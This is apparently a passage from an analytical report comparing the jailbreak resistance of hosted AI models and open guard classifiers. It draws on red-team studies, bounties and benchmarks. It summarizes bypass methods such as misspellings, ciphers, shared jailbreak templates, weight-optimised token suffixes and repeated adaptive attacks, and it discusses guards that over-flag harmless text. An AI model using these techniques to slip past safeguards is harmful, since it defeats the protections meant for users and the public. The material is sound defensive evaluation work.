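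Amazon's models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts, but longer attacks succeeded against it only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Given the size of the test, its lead over the best Claude model could be chance, but its improvement relative to the others shows that a ranking from single prompts can mislead a buyer. Results also depend on settings. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, which was the default, and about half as often with it on. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money could therefore lose much of the protection they expected from a published score.

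Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits when buyers conclude that a model's own safeguards are not enough. That is a reason for others to repeat its tests, but FAR.AI's results make Cisco's low marks for Google and xAI easier to believe.

Digital Trends reported that Cisco's researchers also got potentially dangerous biology answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because a universal jailbreak had to succeed on three-quarters of a domain's requests, and a few dangerous answers fall far short of that. Digital Trends did not report how much the answers would have helped a novice.

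### How long expert attackers need

The UK AI Security Institute's specialists have broken the safeguards of every system they have tested. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from late 2025, that for some models the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, rather than to get a single bad answer, rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

Davies says that jailbreaking the same system took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

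The increase from minutes to hours is a real gain, particularly since Davies notes that attackers' methods improved over the same period. Seven hours is still just one working day for a specialist, though a novice working alone would probably need far longer.

These times also predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so current systems may take longer to break. They still explain how the institute's perfect record of breaking safeguards and FAR.AI's two success rates of zero can both be true. The institute's experts keep changing an attack until it works, whereas FAR.AI measured how many ready-made attacks worked immediately.

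### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, before FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic took both models offline. The ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, according to F5 (2026).

Part of the dispute concerned an alleged cybersecurity jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes an account in The Atlantic in which the security researcher Katie Moussouris says that someone gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code and asked it to review the code for security problems. The model refused, but it complied when asked to fix the code, and some further manual steps followed. In her view, the model was "working as intended" for defenders.

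On that account, the exchange hardly counts as a jailbreak. Programmers need to repair insecure code, and a safeguard that stopped them would leave more software open to attack. But a repair also reveals where the flaw was, which could help someone attack copies that haven't been fixed. A classifier cannot allow the repair while withholding that information, so the disagreement was partly about what the safeguard should permit, and more red teaming cannot settle that question.

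FAR.AI's test could not have settled the question either. Its researchers deliberately removed requests that an attacker could make innocent by rewording them, which made the results cleaner but excluded the kind of case at issue here. They also tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the ban had ended, so their results may not apply to the safeguards running in June.

### Money and strong safeguards

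Google and SpaceXAI are well funded, but their models did badly in both FAR.AI's and Cisco's tests, so a large budget is evidently not enough to produce strong safeguards. The comparison cannot show that money is unnecessary, because Anthropic and OpenAI are also well funded and none of these studies measured how much each company spent on safeguards.

Davies found only a weak relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Between SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the universal jailbreaks in biology disappeared, but the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

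Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both deployed by July 2025. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier record of repeated attacks and redesigns at Anthropic, but four companies are too few to establish it. A small developer that builds on a hosted model also gets the provider's safeguards, whether strong or weak. None of these comparisons tested the open guard models that other small developers rely on.

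## What the makers of open guard models report about adversarial testing

A developer who runs an open model behind an open guard does not get the safeguards that come with a hosted model from Anthropic or OpenAI. To judge how well the guard resists attack, the developer usually has to start with the model card or technical report that its maker publishes with it. For the best-known open guards, these documents mostly give scores on fixed sets of harmful and harmless text.

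Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* is the model card for Llama Guard 4, which checks text and images and can run on a single graphics chip. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard from the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two guards that label text according to a policy the user writes. DARWIN-Guard, from July 2026, is the newest of the four. Qi, Wu and colleagues made it by training Qwen3Guard on machine-generated attacks, as they explain in *DARWIN* (2026). Its model card is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the account ZJU-Safety.

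None of these makers reports how many people attacked its guard, how long they worked or whether anyone could earn a bounty. The makers may have tested their guards privately. OpenAI, for example, pays people to attack its own products and doesn't publish what they find.

### The evidence for each guard

IBM and NVIDIA both mention attacks when describing their guards' training data. IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* lists jailbreak attempts among the problems the guard can check for. According to *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B*, IBM's card for an earlier version, the company's internal red teaming informed the synthetic part of the training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* reports that synthetic material, including jailbreak prompts, makes up about a tenth of that guard's training data. NVIDIA's latest guard, which its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) dates to June, combines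 this earlier guard with the ability to apply a user's own policy.

The table gives some results as F1 scores. F1 combines recall (the share of harmful texts a guard catches) with precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful), and a perfect guard would score 100. WildGuardTest is a public test set that mixes direct requests with jailbreaks, and JailbreakHub is a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. "Not reported" means that the maker's document gives no information on the point. A dash means that the point was not checked for this report.

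| Guard | Human attack hours, attackers and bounty | Adaptive attacks on the guard | Adversarial prompts in training | Static adversarial test | Refusal rate on ordinary traffic | Stated warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported (11% of harmless answers in an in-house test) | Adversarial or prompt injection attacks may get past it |
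| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Not reported | Not reported | Synthetic prompts for a policy that includes jailbreaks | 88.9 F1 on WildGuardTest | Not reported | Targeted attacks may get past it; not a complete solution |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Not reported | Not reported | Examples of conflicting instructions | Not reported for classification | Not reported | A dedicated classifier may do better; not for direct use by the public |
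| DARWIN-Guard | Not reported | By software, during training | Yes, machine-generated | Caught 83.2% (card) or 95.2% (paper) of JailbreakHub | Not reported (about 0% of exam-style questions) | Does not replace a safety review of the product |
| Granite Guardian | – | – | Synthetic data informed by internal red teaming (version 3.1) | – | – | – |
| Nemotron guards | – | – | Synthetic jailbreak prompts (Nemotron 3) | – | – | – |
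| ShieldGemma (9B) | – | – | – | 54.2 F1 on WildGuardTest, according to Qwen Team | – | – |
| WildGuard (7B) | – | – | – | 88.9 F1 on WildGuardTest, according to Qwen Team | – | – |

WildGuard and Qwen3Guard tie on WildGuardTest, but WildGuard's makers also built that test, which may have helped their guard.

Meta reports that in an in-house test on English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. Meta doesn't describe any of these texts as attacks. If they were ordinary examples, the guard would miss nearly a third of harmful English answers that nobody had tried to disguise.

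An 11% false-positive rate would be intolerable in production, where Anthropic's system refuses only 0.05% of traffic. Meta's test probably contains much more borderline material than real traffic, so the guard's false-positive rate in production is likely far lower, but a developer would have to run the guard on their own traffic to find out.

Qwen3Guard's headline score also combines results from two modes. The guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the developer decides whether to block controversial texts (strict mode) or allow them (loose mode). Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for the largest version on seven sets of English prompts, using the better-scoring mode for each set. The average is 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard that Qwen Team tested in a single mode. Qwen Team discloses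 that it chose the mode set by set. A developer can also pick the mode that suits a product, but picking well requires labelled examples from that product, which a small developer may not have.

Qwen Team also made a streaming version, which checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. In about 86% of harmful answers, it first flagged the text in the same sentence where human annotators had marked the start of the harm. It was slower on the informal reasoning that some models write before they answer, and caught harmful content there within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. A developer who shows users that reasoning would therefore sometimes show them a good deal of harmful text before the classifier flags it.

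### DARWIN-Guard and training on attacks

Qi and colleagues began with the largest version of Qwen3Guard. They used software to disguise harmful prompts, trained the guard on the results, and then used the software to search for new disguises that the improved guard would miss. They also disguised harmless prompts so that the guard would learn to judge the underlying request.

Their most informative test used families of attack that they had kept out of training. Early in the process, 54% of these attacks got past the guard, and by the end 26% did. A comparison guard trained on a fixed set of disguises still let through 49%. Training against changing attacks therefore helped the guard stop unfamiliar ones too. But the same team built the guard and the attack software, so attacks developed by outsiders might well succeed more often.

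The harmless training prompts were essential for keeping the guard from blocking too much. When trained without the disguised ones, the guard caught more harmful prompts but passed only 59% of a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, down from 80%. When trained without any harmless prompts, it had the highest detection rate, but it passed only 25% of that set and blocked about 42% of questions from PIQA, a test of common sense about everyday physical tasks.

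Even the finished guard blocks one in five of the harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. It passes nearly everything in the other harmless sets, but most of those contain exam questions, arithmetic problems and news stories. Each of the seven guards that ZJU-Safety compares on such material passed at least 98.9% of it on average, so these sets hardly distinguish good guards from bad ones.

The paper and the card also give different results on JailbreakHub. Qi and colleagues report that DARWIN-Guard caught 95.2% of prompts, while ZJU-Safety reports 83.2%. Both give 80.4% for the original Qwen3Guard, so the extra training raised the detection rate by either about 15 points or about 3. Neither document explains the difference. The figures may come from two versions of the guard, in which case a developer who downloads it cannot be sure of getting the better one.

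DARWIN-Guard checks only users' prompts, so a developer would need a second guard to check the model's answers. It has had little use so far, with 117 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, compared with about 155,000 for Llama Guard 4.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and policies written by the user

Most guards learn during training what counts as harmful. gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives a written policy along with each text, works out whether the text breaks it, and shows its reasoning. A dating service and a chemistry tutor could use the same guard with different rules, without training it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed.

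In its main test, OpenAI gave the guard several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the guard was right about every one. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as a version of GPT-5 (43.2%). These scores sound worse than they are. If there were five policies and the guard's errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy:

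0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47.

With ten policies, it would correspond to about 93%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or describe any of the texts as attacks.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model should review. A small developer could do the same, but would then depend on the smaller classifiers to notice an attack, as Anthropic does with its cascade.

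### Jailbreak tests of chat models

OpenAI also publishes jailbreak results for gpt-oss-safeguard. It ran known jailbreaks against the two versions as if they were chatbots, in case someone used them that way. The larger one avoided unsafe answers 98% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of harm, and the smaller one 92% to 96%. These are not detection rates, because the test didn't measure how well the models recognise disguised requests in someone else's conversation.

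OpenAI argues that resistance to jailbreaks matters less for these models because it recommends them only for internal use, where the public doesn't talk to them directly. This is only partly convincing, because a guard still has to read text that attackers wrote, which can include instructions meant for the guard.

Another of OpenAI's chat tests, closer to this problem, measured whether a user's message could make the model produce a phrase that its standing instructions prohibited. The larger version resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, and both did worse than the ordinary models OpenAI made them from. A guard faces a similar conflict when the text under review contains instructions that contradict its policy. OpenAI did not run this test on classification, so attackers might overturn the guard's verdicts more or less often than these figures suggest.

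Qwen Team's report also includes a result that could be mistaken for a test of the guard. Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard's judgments as a reward to train a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, then tested the chat model on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreaks. The share of answers that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 86.5%. The guard took no part in the final test, so the improvement is in the chat model. When Qwen Team rewarded safety alone, the chat model reached 99.7% by refusing almost everything.

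In a second experiment, apparently with the same prompts, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard monitored the chat model as it wrote. Whenever the guard flagged the text, other software made the model go back and try again. The share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, or from 43.8% to 72.0% when the model reasoned before answering. This is the closest Qwen Team came to an adversarial test of the guard in use, and 14% to 28% of the answers were still unsafe. The figures don't show how often the guard missed the harm and how often the model ran out of retries.

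The results also depended on the judge. Qwen Team used WildGuard as a second judge, and it rated 64.7% of the chat model's original answers safe, while the larger model rated 47.5% safe. Either the larger model was too strict or WildGuard rated many harmful answers safe, which would be a problem for anyone who uses WildGuard to filter answers.

### Many kinds of harm or a few kinds of weapon

Open guard models cover many more kinds of harm than Anthropic's classifiers, which concentrate on a few kinds of weapon. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories, from violent crime and child sexual exploitation to defamation and false information about elections. Qwen3Guard has nine, with weapons included under violence. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists 23 categories and nine languages.

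This breadth suits most small developers. A company that runs a tutoring or companionship app is far more likely to encounter harassment, sexual content or a user at risk of self-harm than a user trying to build a weapon, so a guard that covered only nerve agents would be nearly useless to it.

However, a broad average can hide a complete failure in one category. Llama Guard 4 does have a category for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons, but Meta publishes only an average over 13 categories that all count equally. The 69% average in English is consistent with the guard catching every weapons example. It is equally consistent with the guard catching none of them and about 75% of everything else, since

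(12 × 75% + 0%) / 13 ≈ 69%.

The makers of Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and DARWIN-Guard don't report that specialists in biology, chemistry or nuclear science tested the guards on weapons questions. OpenAI added no biological or cybersecurity data when it trained gpt-oss-safeguard, so it concluded that its earlier study of worst-case misuse of the underlying models still applied. That study examined how much harm someone could do with those models, so it doesn't establish whether gpt-oss-safeguard would notice a user asking for help with a pathogen.

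Writing a policy doesn't solve this problem for a small developer, because a useful policy on biological weapons has to separate dangerous questions that look innocent from harmless ones that look alarming, and the developer lacks the expertise to do that. An open guard may still catch plain requests for a weapon quite reliably, but there is much less reason to trust it to catch a technical question that a determined person has spent days disguising.

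### The makers' case

The makers can fairly reply that anyone may test an open guard. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes one such test, GuardBench, which researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created to rank guards by how well they flag harmful prompts and answers. Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places. Outsiders can't download Anthropic's classifiers and do the same. Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities in Llama Guard. OpenAI worked for months with ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, before releasing gpt-oss-safeguard as a preview to collect feedback.

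This openness is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the work, and GuardBench is only a static test. Meta promises only to look into improvements for future versions, which developers would have to notice and install.

The makers also present their guards as one part of a larger system. Meta designed Llama Guard 4 to work alongside a chat model and says that checking both requests and answers gives extra security. It directs developers concerned about attacks to Llama Prompt Guard 2, a separate model that detects them. Qwen Team says that Qwen3Guard is "not a complete solution".

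Extra layers help. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, and up to 10% if they made the same ones. An attacker looks for a disguise that gets past both, so the combined miss rate under attack will tend towards 10%. Qwen Team's experiment with the streaming guard measured a combination of layers, but only on fixed prompts. Meta mentions internal tests of input and output filtering but gives no figures for them.

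The makers' best argument for leaving evaluation to users is that people disagree about what a guard should block. Qwen Team found that WildGuard suited one public test set well but was far too strict for another, and Meta publishes no comparison with rival guards because their policies differ from its own. IBM, NVIDIA and OpenAI let users supply their own rules. A maker cannot test a policy that a user has yet to write, so the user has to evaluate how the guard performs with it.

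IBM provides worked examples of custom risks for Granite Guardian. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, so a small developer doesn't have to write rules for teenagers from scratch. But the developer still has to test whether the guard follows those rules when someone tries to get round them. Meta's licence makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether its models are appropriate for their purpose.

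Makers avoid comparing their guards because their policies differ, but that doesn't explain the lack of published attacks. Almost any developer would want to block help with a chemical weapon, whatever its other rules. A maker could test its guard on that subject alone, with human attackers and expert graders, and publish the hours spent attacking, the refusal rate and the number of successful attacks.

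## Independent tests of open guard models

Anyone can download an open guard and attack it, and since 2025 several groups of outside researchers have done so. Their results vary widely, even for the same guard. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) found that Llama Guard 3 8B, then by far the most downloaded guard, missed one of 100 plainly harmful prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that it missed 78% of 935 prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since Young's included hundreds of jailbreaks.

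### Public prompts and new prompts

Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Most came from published collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and 500 were harmless messages from a public set of conversations. Young wrote the other 145. Of these, 135 were meant to be harmful, and more than half presented the request as part of someone's business or research.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8% and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B at 81.0%. No other guard exceeded 63%. But Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and Young reports that every guard scored lower on the new prompts.

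Part of that drop comes from the different proportions of harmless and harmful prompts in the two sets. Accuracy counts both the harmless prompts a guard passes and the harmful ones it catches. By Young's totals, the public set has 500 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, while the new set has 10 harmless and 135 harmful. A guard that passed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one.

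The last two columns of the table cover only the harmful prompts. These figures were calculated from Young's totals and do not appear in the paper. They are ranges because Young doesn't report each guard's results on the ten harmless new prompts, and they are approximate because the paper's prompt counts for individual sources add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445.

| Guard | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
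|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
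| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The large drops in performance for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B remain when the new prompts are compared with only the harmful public ones. The drop nearly disappears for Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, which did about as badly on the harmful public prompts as on the new ones.

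Young argues that the size of the drop should be the main measure of a guard, and suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. This is poor advice, because Granite Guardian 3.3 8B scored within five points of both on the new prompts, inside the margin of error of about eight points for 145 prompts, and did far better than either on everything else. The two recommended guards also let through only about 65% of harmless prompts, and a test set that is 93% harmful favors guards that flag too much.

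### Whether the guards had seen the public prompts before

Young suspects contamination, meaning that the guards' training data included the public prompts or very similar ones. Young inferred this from the drop in scores without examining any training data, and acknowledges that the drop could have other causes, such as a difference in style between the two sets.

Most of the public prompts state a harmful aim openly, while the new ones hide it in a plausible professional setting. Some of the new prompts may not be harmful at all. One of Young's examples is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access), which many moderators would allow. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but that doesn't mean the makers of Qwen3Guard intended it to block such questions.

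Bassani and Sanchez ran a better controlled test, because they kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the jailbreak wrapped around them. Four versions of Granite Guardian missed at most 2% of requests inside one published jailbreak. When the researchers reworded the jailbreak but kept its logic, the same four guards missed between 29% and 98%. They conclude that the guards may have been trained on the original or something similar. However, the new wording also worked better against guards that had already missed more requests with the old one. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 15% to 68%, so the reworded jailbreak was probably a stronger attack as well as one less like the training data.

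*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper that introduces a new guard and compares it with existing ones, also marks two of the scores for NVIDIA's 8B guard with a warning about leaked test data.

### Guards that answered the request

Two of the guards in Young's study sometimes wrote what a harmful prompt asked for instead of classifying it. Nemotron Safety Guard 8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young found these cases with software that flagged long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

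Young argues that this turns a defence into a source of harmful content, but that would be true only if the product showed users the guard's output, which it normally has no reason to do. A more likely danger is that the surrounding software checks for the word "unsafe", doesn't find it and lets the prompt through. A developer can prevent this by blocking any prompt that the guard doesn't clearly label safe or unsafe.

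Granite Guardian 3.2 5B flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. For the remaining 38% or so, it apparently gave no verdict that Young's software could read. Its low score may therefore reflect poor compatibility with the software as much as a limited ability to recognise harm.

A guard's accuracy can also depend on its instructions. Young ran five of the guards with seven sets of instructions. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A developer who writes new instructions for a guard can't assume that its published scores still apply.

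### Misspellings, disguises and jailbreaks

Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 13 guards and a general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, which they ran with two sets of instructions. They altered 100 harmful prompts in various ways and made most of the same alterations to 100 harmless ones. They needed the harmless prompts to distinguish guards that classified altered requests by their meaning from guards that flagged anything unusual.

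Simple changes to harmful prompts got them past most guards. The researchers misspelled each keyword once, trying several kinds of misspelling. If an attacker could choose the most effective kind for each prompt, Llama Guard 3 8B would miss 20% of harmful prompts, up from 1% when the prompts were unaltered. It missed about a third when the researchers disguised the keywords or replaced direct wording with hints. Ciphers were the most effective, and for 12 of the 15 entries, at least one cipher got every harmful prompt through. An attacker would still need the main model to understand the cipher, but many models can.

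The researchers also placed the requests inside 84 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting prompts, which sounds respectable. Yet for every one of the 100 requests, at least one template worked. This is about what anyone should expect from a 10% miss rate and 84 tries. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

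1 − 0.9⁸⁴ ≈ 99.99%.

Nine of the 15 entries failed on every request by this measure.

The four Granite Guardian models were the most robust. They missed at most 5% of misspelled harmful prompts and 8% of those in templates, even when the attacker could choose the most effective version. But they also flagged between 7% and 62% of misspelled harmless prompts, depending on the model and the kind of misspelling, while the other guards flagged no more than 3%. Some of Granite Guardian's apparent robustness therefore came from flagging odd text as dangerous. That would be a serious problem in a tutoring app for children, or in any product whose users type quickly or write in a second language.

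Llama Guard 4 shows a similar pattern in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. It missed 38% of ordinary harmful requests but only 16% of altered ones, and its false alarms on harmless requests rose from 7% to 24% when those were altered. This suggests that the guard was reacting partly to the alterations themselves. Qwen3Guard 4B behaved more as expected. It missed 9% of ordinary harmful requests and 18% of altered ones, while its false alarms stayed at 4%.

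No guard withstood the last of Bassani and Sanchez's attacks, in which software used each guard's weights to find meaningless text that would change its verdict. Adding a single token got harmful prompts past the guards 44.5% of the time on average, and slightly longer additions got between 81% and 100% of them past each guard. An attacker can do this to an open guard because its weights are public, but would still have to get the main model to answer the prompt.

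Bassani and Sanchez warn that good results in their tests do not prove a guard is robust. They used only 100 harmful prompts, all blunt and in English. A guard that passes might still fail on subtler requests, although failure on such easy prompts does reveal a weakness.

### Ordinary detection on a large scale

In a much larger comparison, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 guards on 79,331 texts. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the best recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe texts. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught only 33%, and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%.

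Hardly any of these texts were attacks. About 85% came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text scored automatically for features such as insults, threats and swearing. Only 257 texts, or 0.3%, came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests for testing language models. Harsh and colleagues also removed texts about terrorism and weapons from another of their sources. Their results are therefore useful to someone who moderates comments, but they provide very little evidence of how well a guard would detect deliberate attempts to get past it.

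The order depends on several choices, even as a ranking of ordinary detection. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have been 46.75% and the model would have ranked tenth. Their counts also imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the safe texts. Nemotron Safety Guard came narrowly first on F1, which penalises false alarms as well as misses.

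The definition of "unsafe" matters as much. The researchers labelled a text from RealToxicityPrompts unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the texts in the benchmark would count as unsafe, and with 0.7 only 24.5% would. Qwen3Guard's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be 96.5% at 0.3 and 33.8% at 0.7, although its output would be the same. Changing the cut-off did not affect which three guards had the highest recall, so that part of the ranking is fairly reliable.

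Guards also follow different policies. Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of the profanity but only 19% of the violent texts. Profanity is not among the 14 categories that Meta trained it to detect, so letting swearing through was mostly correct under its own policy. The score for gpt-oss-safeguard depends partly on the policy the testers gave it. Harsh and colleagues call guards with such low recall dangerous. Such guards would be dangerous on a children's forum, but a developer of a coding assistant may not care whether users swear.

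Policy differences don't explain every disagreement between tests. Harsh and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 54.5% of the StrongREJECT requests they used, while in *DARWIN*, Qi and colleagues report 98.4% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the smaller guard caught all the HarmBench requests in Harsh and colleagues' test. The two teams may have run the guard differently or used different parts of StrongREJECT, but neither paper establishes the cause.

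In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how the policy being enforced affects the performance of 19 open and commercial guards. They collected more than 150 official policies from eight fields, including finance, education and law, and had language models write texts that broke or followed the rules. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 66 on rules for online communities but only 6 on rules from the EU's data protection law. Llama Guard 2, an older version, scored 64 on the data protection rules.

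Kang and colleagues conclude that newer guards tend to cover more kinds of risk but can get worse at detecting common ones. Developers therefore need to retest a guard after each update, even if its maker reports a higher average score. The researchers also found that most guards remained vulnerable to software-optimised attacks, though they resisted better when the harm was severe.

### A trained guard and a general model with instructions

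The guards in most of these comparisons flag different shares of harmless text, so a guard can detect more harmful text simply by being stricter. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), at FAR.AI and partner institutions, removed this advantage by setting each defence's thresholds so that it refused 15% of harmless queries. They built the defences from open models, with one classifier before the main model and another after it.

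Google's ShieldGemma did best among the guards trained for the purpose, but Gemma 2, the general model that Google trained further to make ShieldGemma, did better when the researchers gave it instructions and a few examples. The extra training therefore seems to have made the classifier worse against these attacks. Most defences built on trained guards were also especially weak on the more dangerous of the two sets of requests, where a useful answer could contribute to severe harm.

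At Anthropic, by contrast, a small Claude model that Sharma and colleagues had trained as a classifier did better than a larger one given only instructions. The two results are compatible, because Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier on the kind of harm they tested, chemical weapons, while ShieldGemma was trained on a few broad categories of objectionable content. Training a guard probably helps when the examples match the threat, and may do little or even hurt when they don't.

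The instructed model also succeeded only against the attacks the researchers tried first. A defence that had cut one attack's success rate to 0% failed against a different attack 71% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a 15% refusal rate is too high for most products and makes the test easy for the defender. At a rate customers would accept, all these defences would probably have let more attacks through.

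### Attackers who learn from the guard's response

Few studies test open guard models against an attacker who can try repeatedly. The most informative is by Qi and colleagues, who used seven automated attack methods, including their own, with up to 60 tries for each harmful request. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the HarmBench requests in their original wording. The weakest method got 58.7% of these requests past it, and the strongest got 99.7% past it after an average of 2.7 tries.

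Attack success rates ranged from 58.7% to 99.7% against the same guard on the same requests, so they depend on the attack method at least as much as on the guard. A higher detection rate on unmodified requests also did not mean greater resistance to attack. YuFeng-XGuard, another open guard, caught only 75.5% of the unmodified HarmBench requests, fewer than Qwen3Guard, yet all seven attack methods succeeded less often against it.

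Qi and colleagues' results warrant caution. Their main comparison of attacks includes Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard but not their own DARWIN-Guard. They also counted an attack on a guard as successful if the disguised request kept its harmful meaning and the guard passed it, whether or not any model would have answered. When the same software attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had to obtain a harmful answer, it succeeded 78.2% of the time and needed 28 tries on average.

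A later version of the researchers' attack software got past an early version of DARWIN-Guard 84% of the time, which shows how quickly a fixed guard can fall behind. If real attackers improve too, a guard that a small developer installs and doesn't update for a year is in much the same position.

Retraining can make guards more resistant to attack. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a small number of trainable parts to existing guards and trained them briefly on attacks. Accuracy under attack rose from less than 5% to 95%, but accuracy on ordinary data fell by 8 percentage points. For a product with few attackers and many ordinary users, the loss could easily outweigh the gain. The 95% also applies only to the attacks they used, and an attacker who studied the new guard might find others that work.

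### Why these rates can't be compared with bounty results

These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's. Qwen3Guard misclassified 96 of Young's 145 new prompts, while participants in Anthropic's bounty found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries to its production system. The first rate is about 130,000 times the second, but that ratio doesn't measure the relative strength of the two systems.

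The two rates measure different things. In Anthropic's bounty, a high-risk vulnerability had to draw detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions from a complete system. Most tests of open guards count a single prompt that passes the guard as a failure, even if the main model would have refused it or given a useless answer. Anthropic's participants may have got many individual prompts past the classifiers without finding a high-risk vulnerability.

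The attempts also differ, because bounty queries include every failed idea and every small variation on it, whereas Young's public jailbreaks were mostly finished attacks that people had thought worth sharing. The guards also cover different subjects and have different false-alarm limits. Anthropic's classifiers mainly cover a few kinds of weapon and refuse 0.05% of traffic, while McKenzie and colleagues allowed their defences to refuse 15% of harmless queries in a test.

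These differences don't all skew the results in the same direction. Counting every prompt that passes a guard exaggerates the danger, because the main model may still refuse. Testing with fixed prompts understates it, because a real attacker can try again. No simple correction would put the results on the same scale.

The tests are still good grounds for rejecting a guard. If misspelling a few words gets a fifth of blunt requests past it, anyone can exploit that weakness, no matter how artificial the test is. The tests also give a developer good reason to distrust a high score on public prompts.

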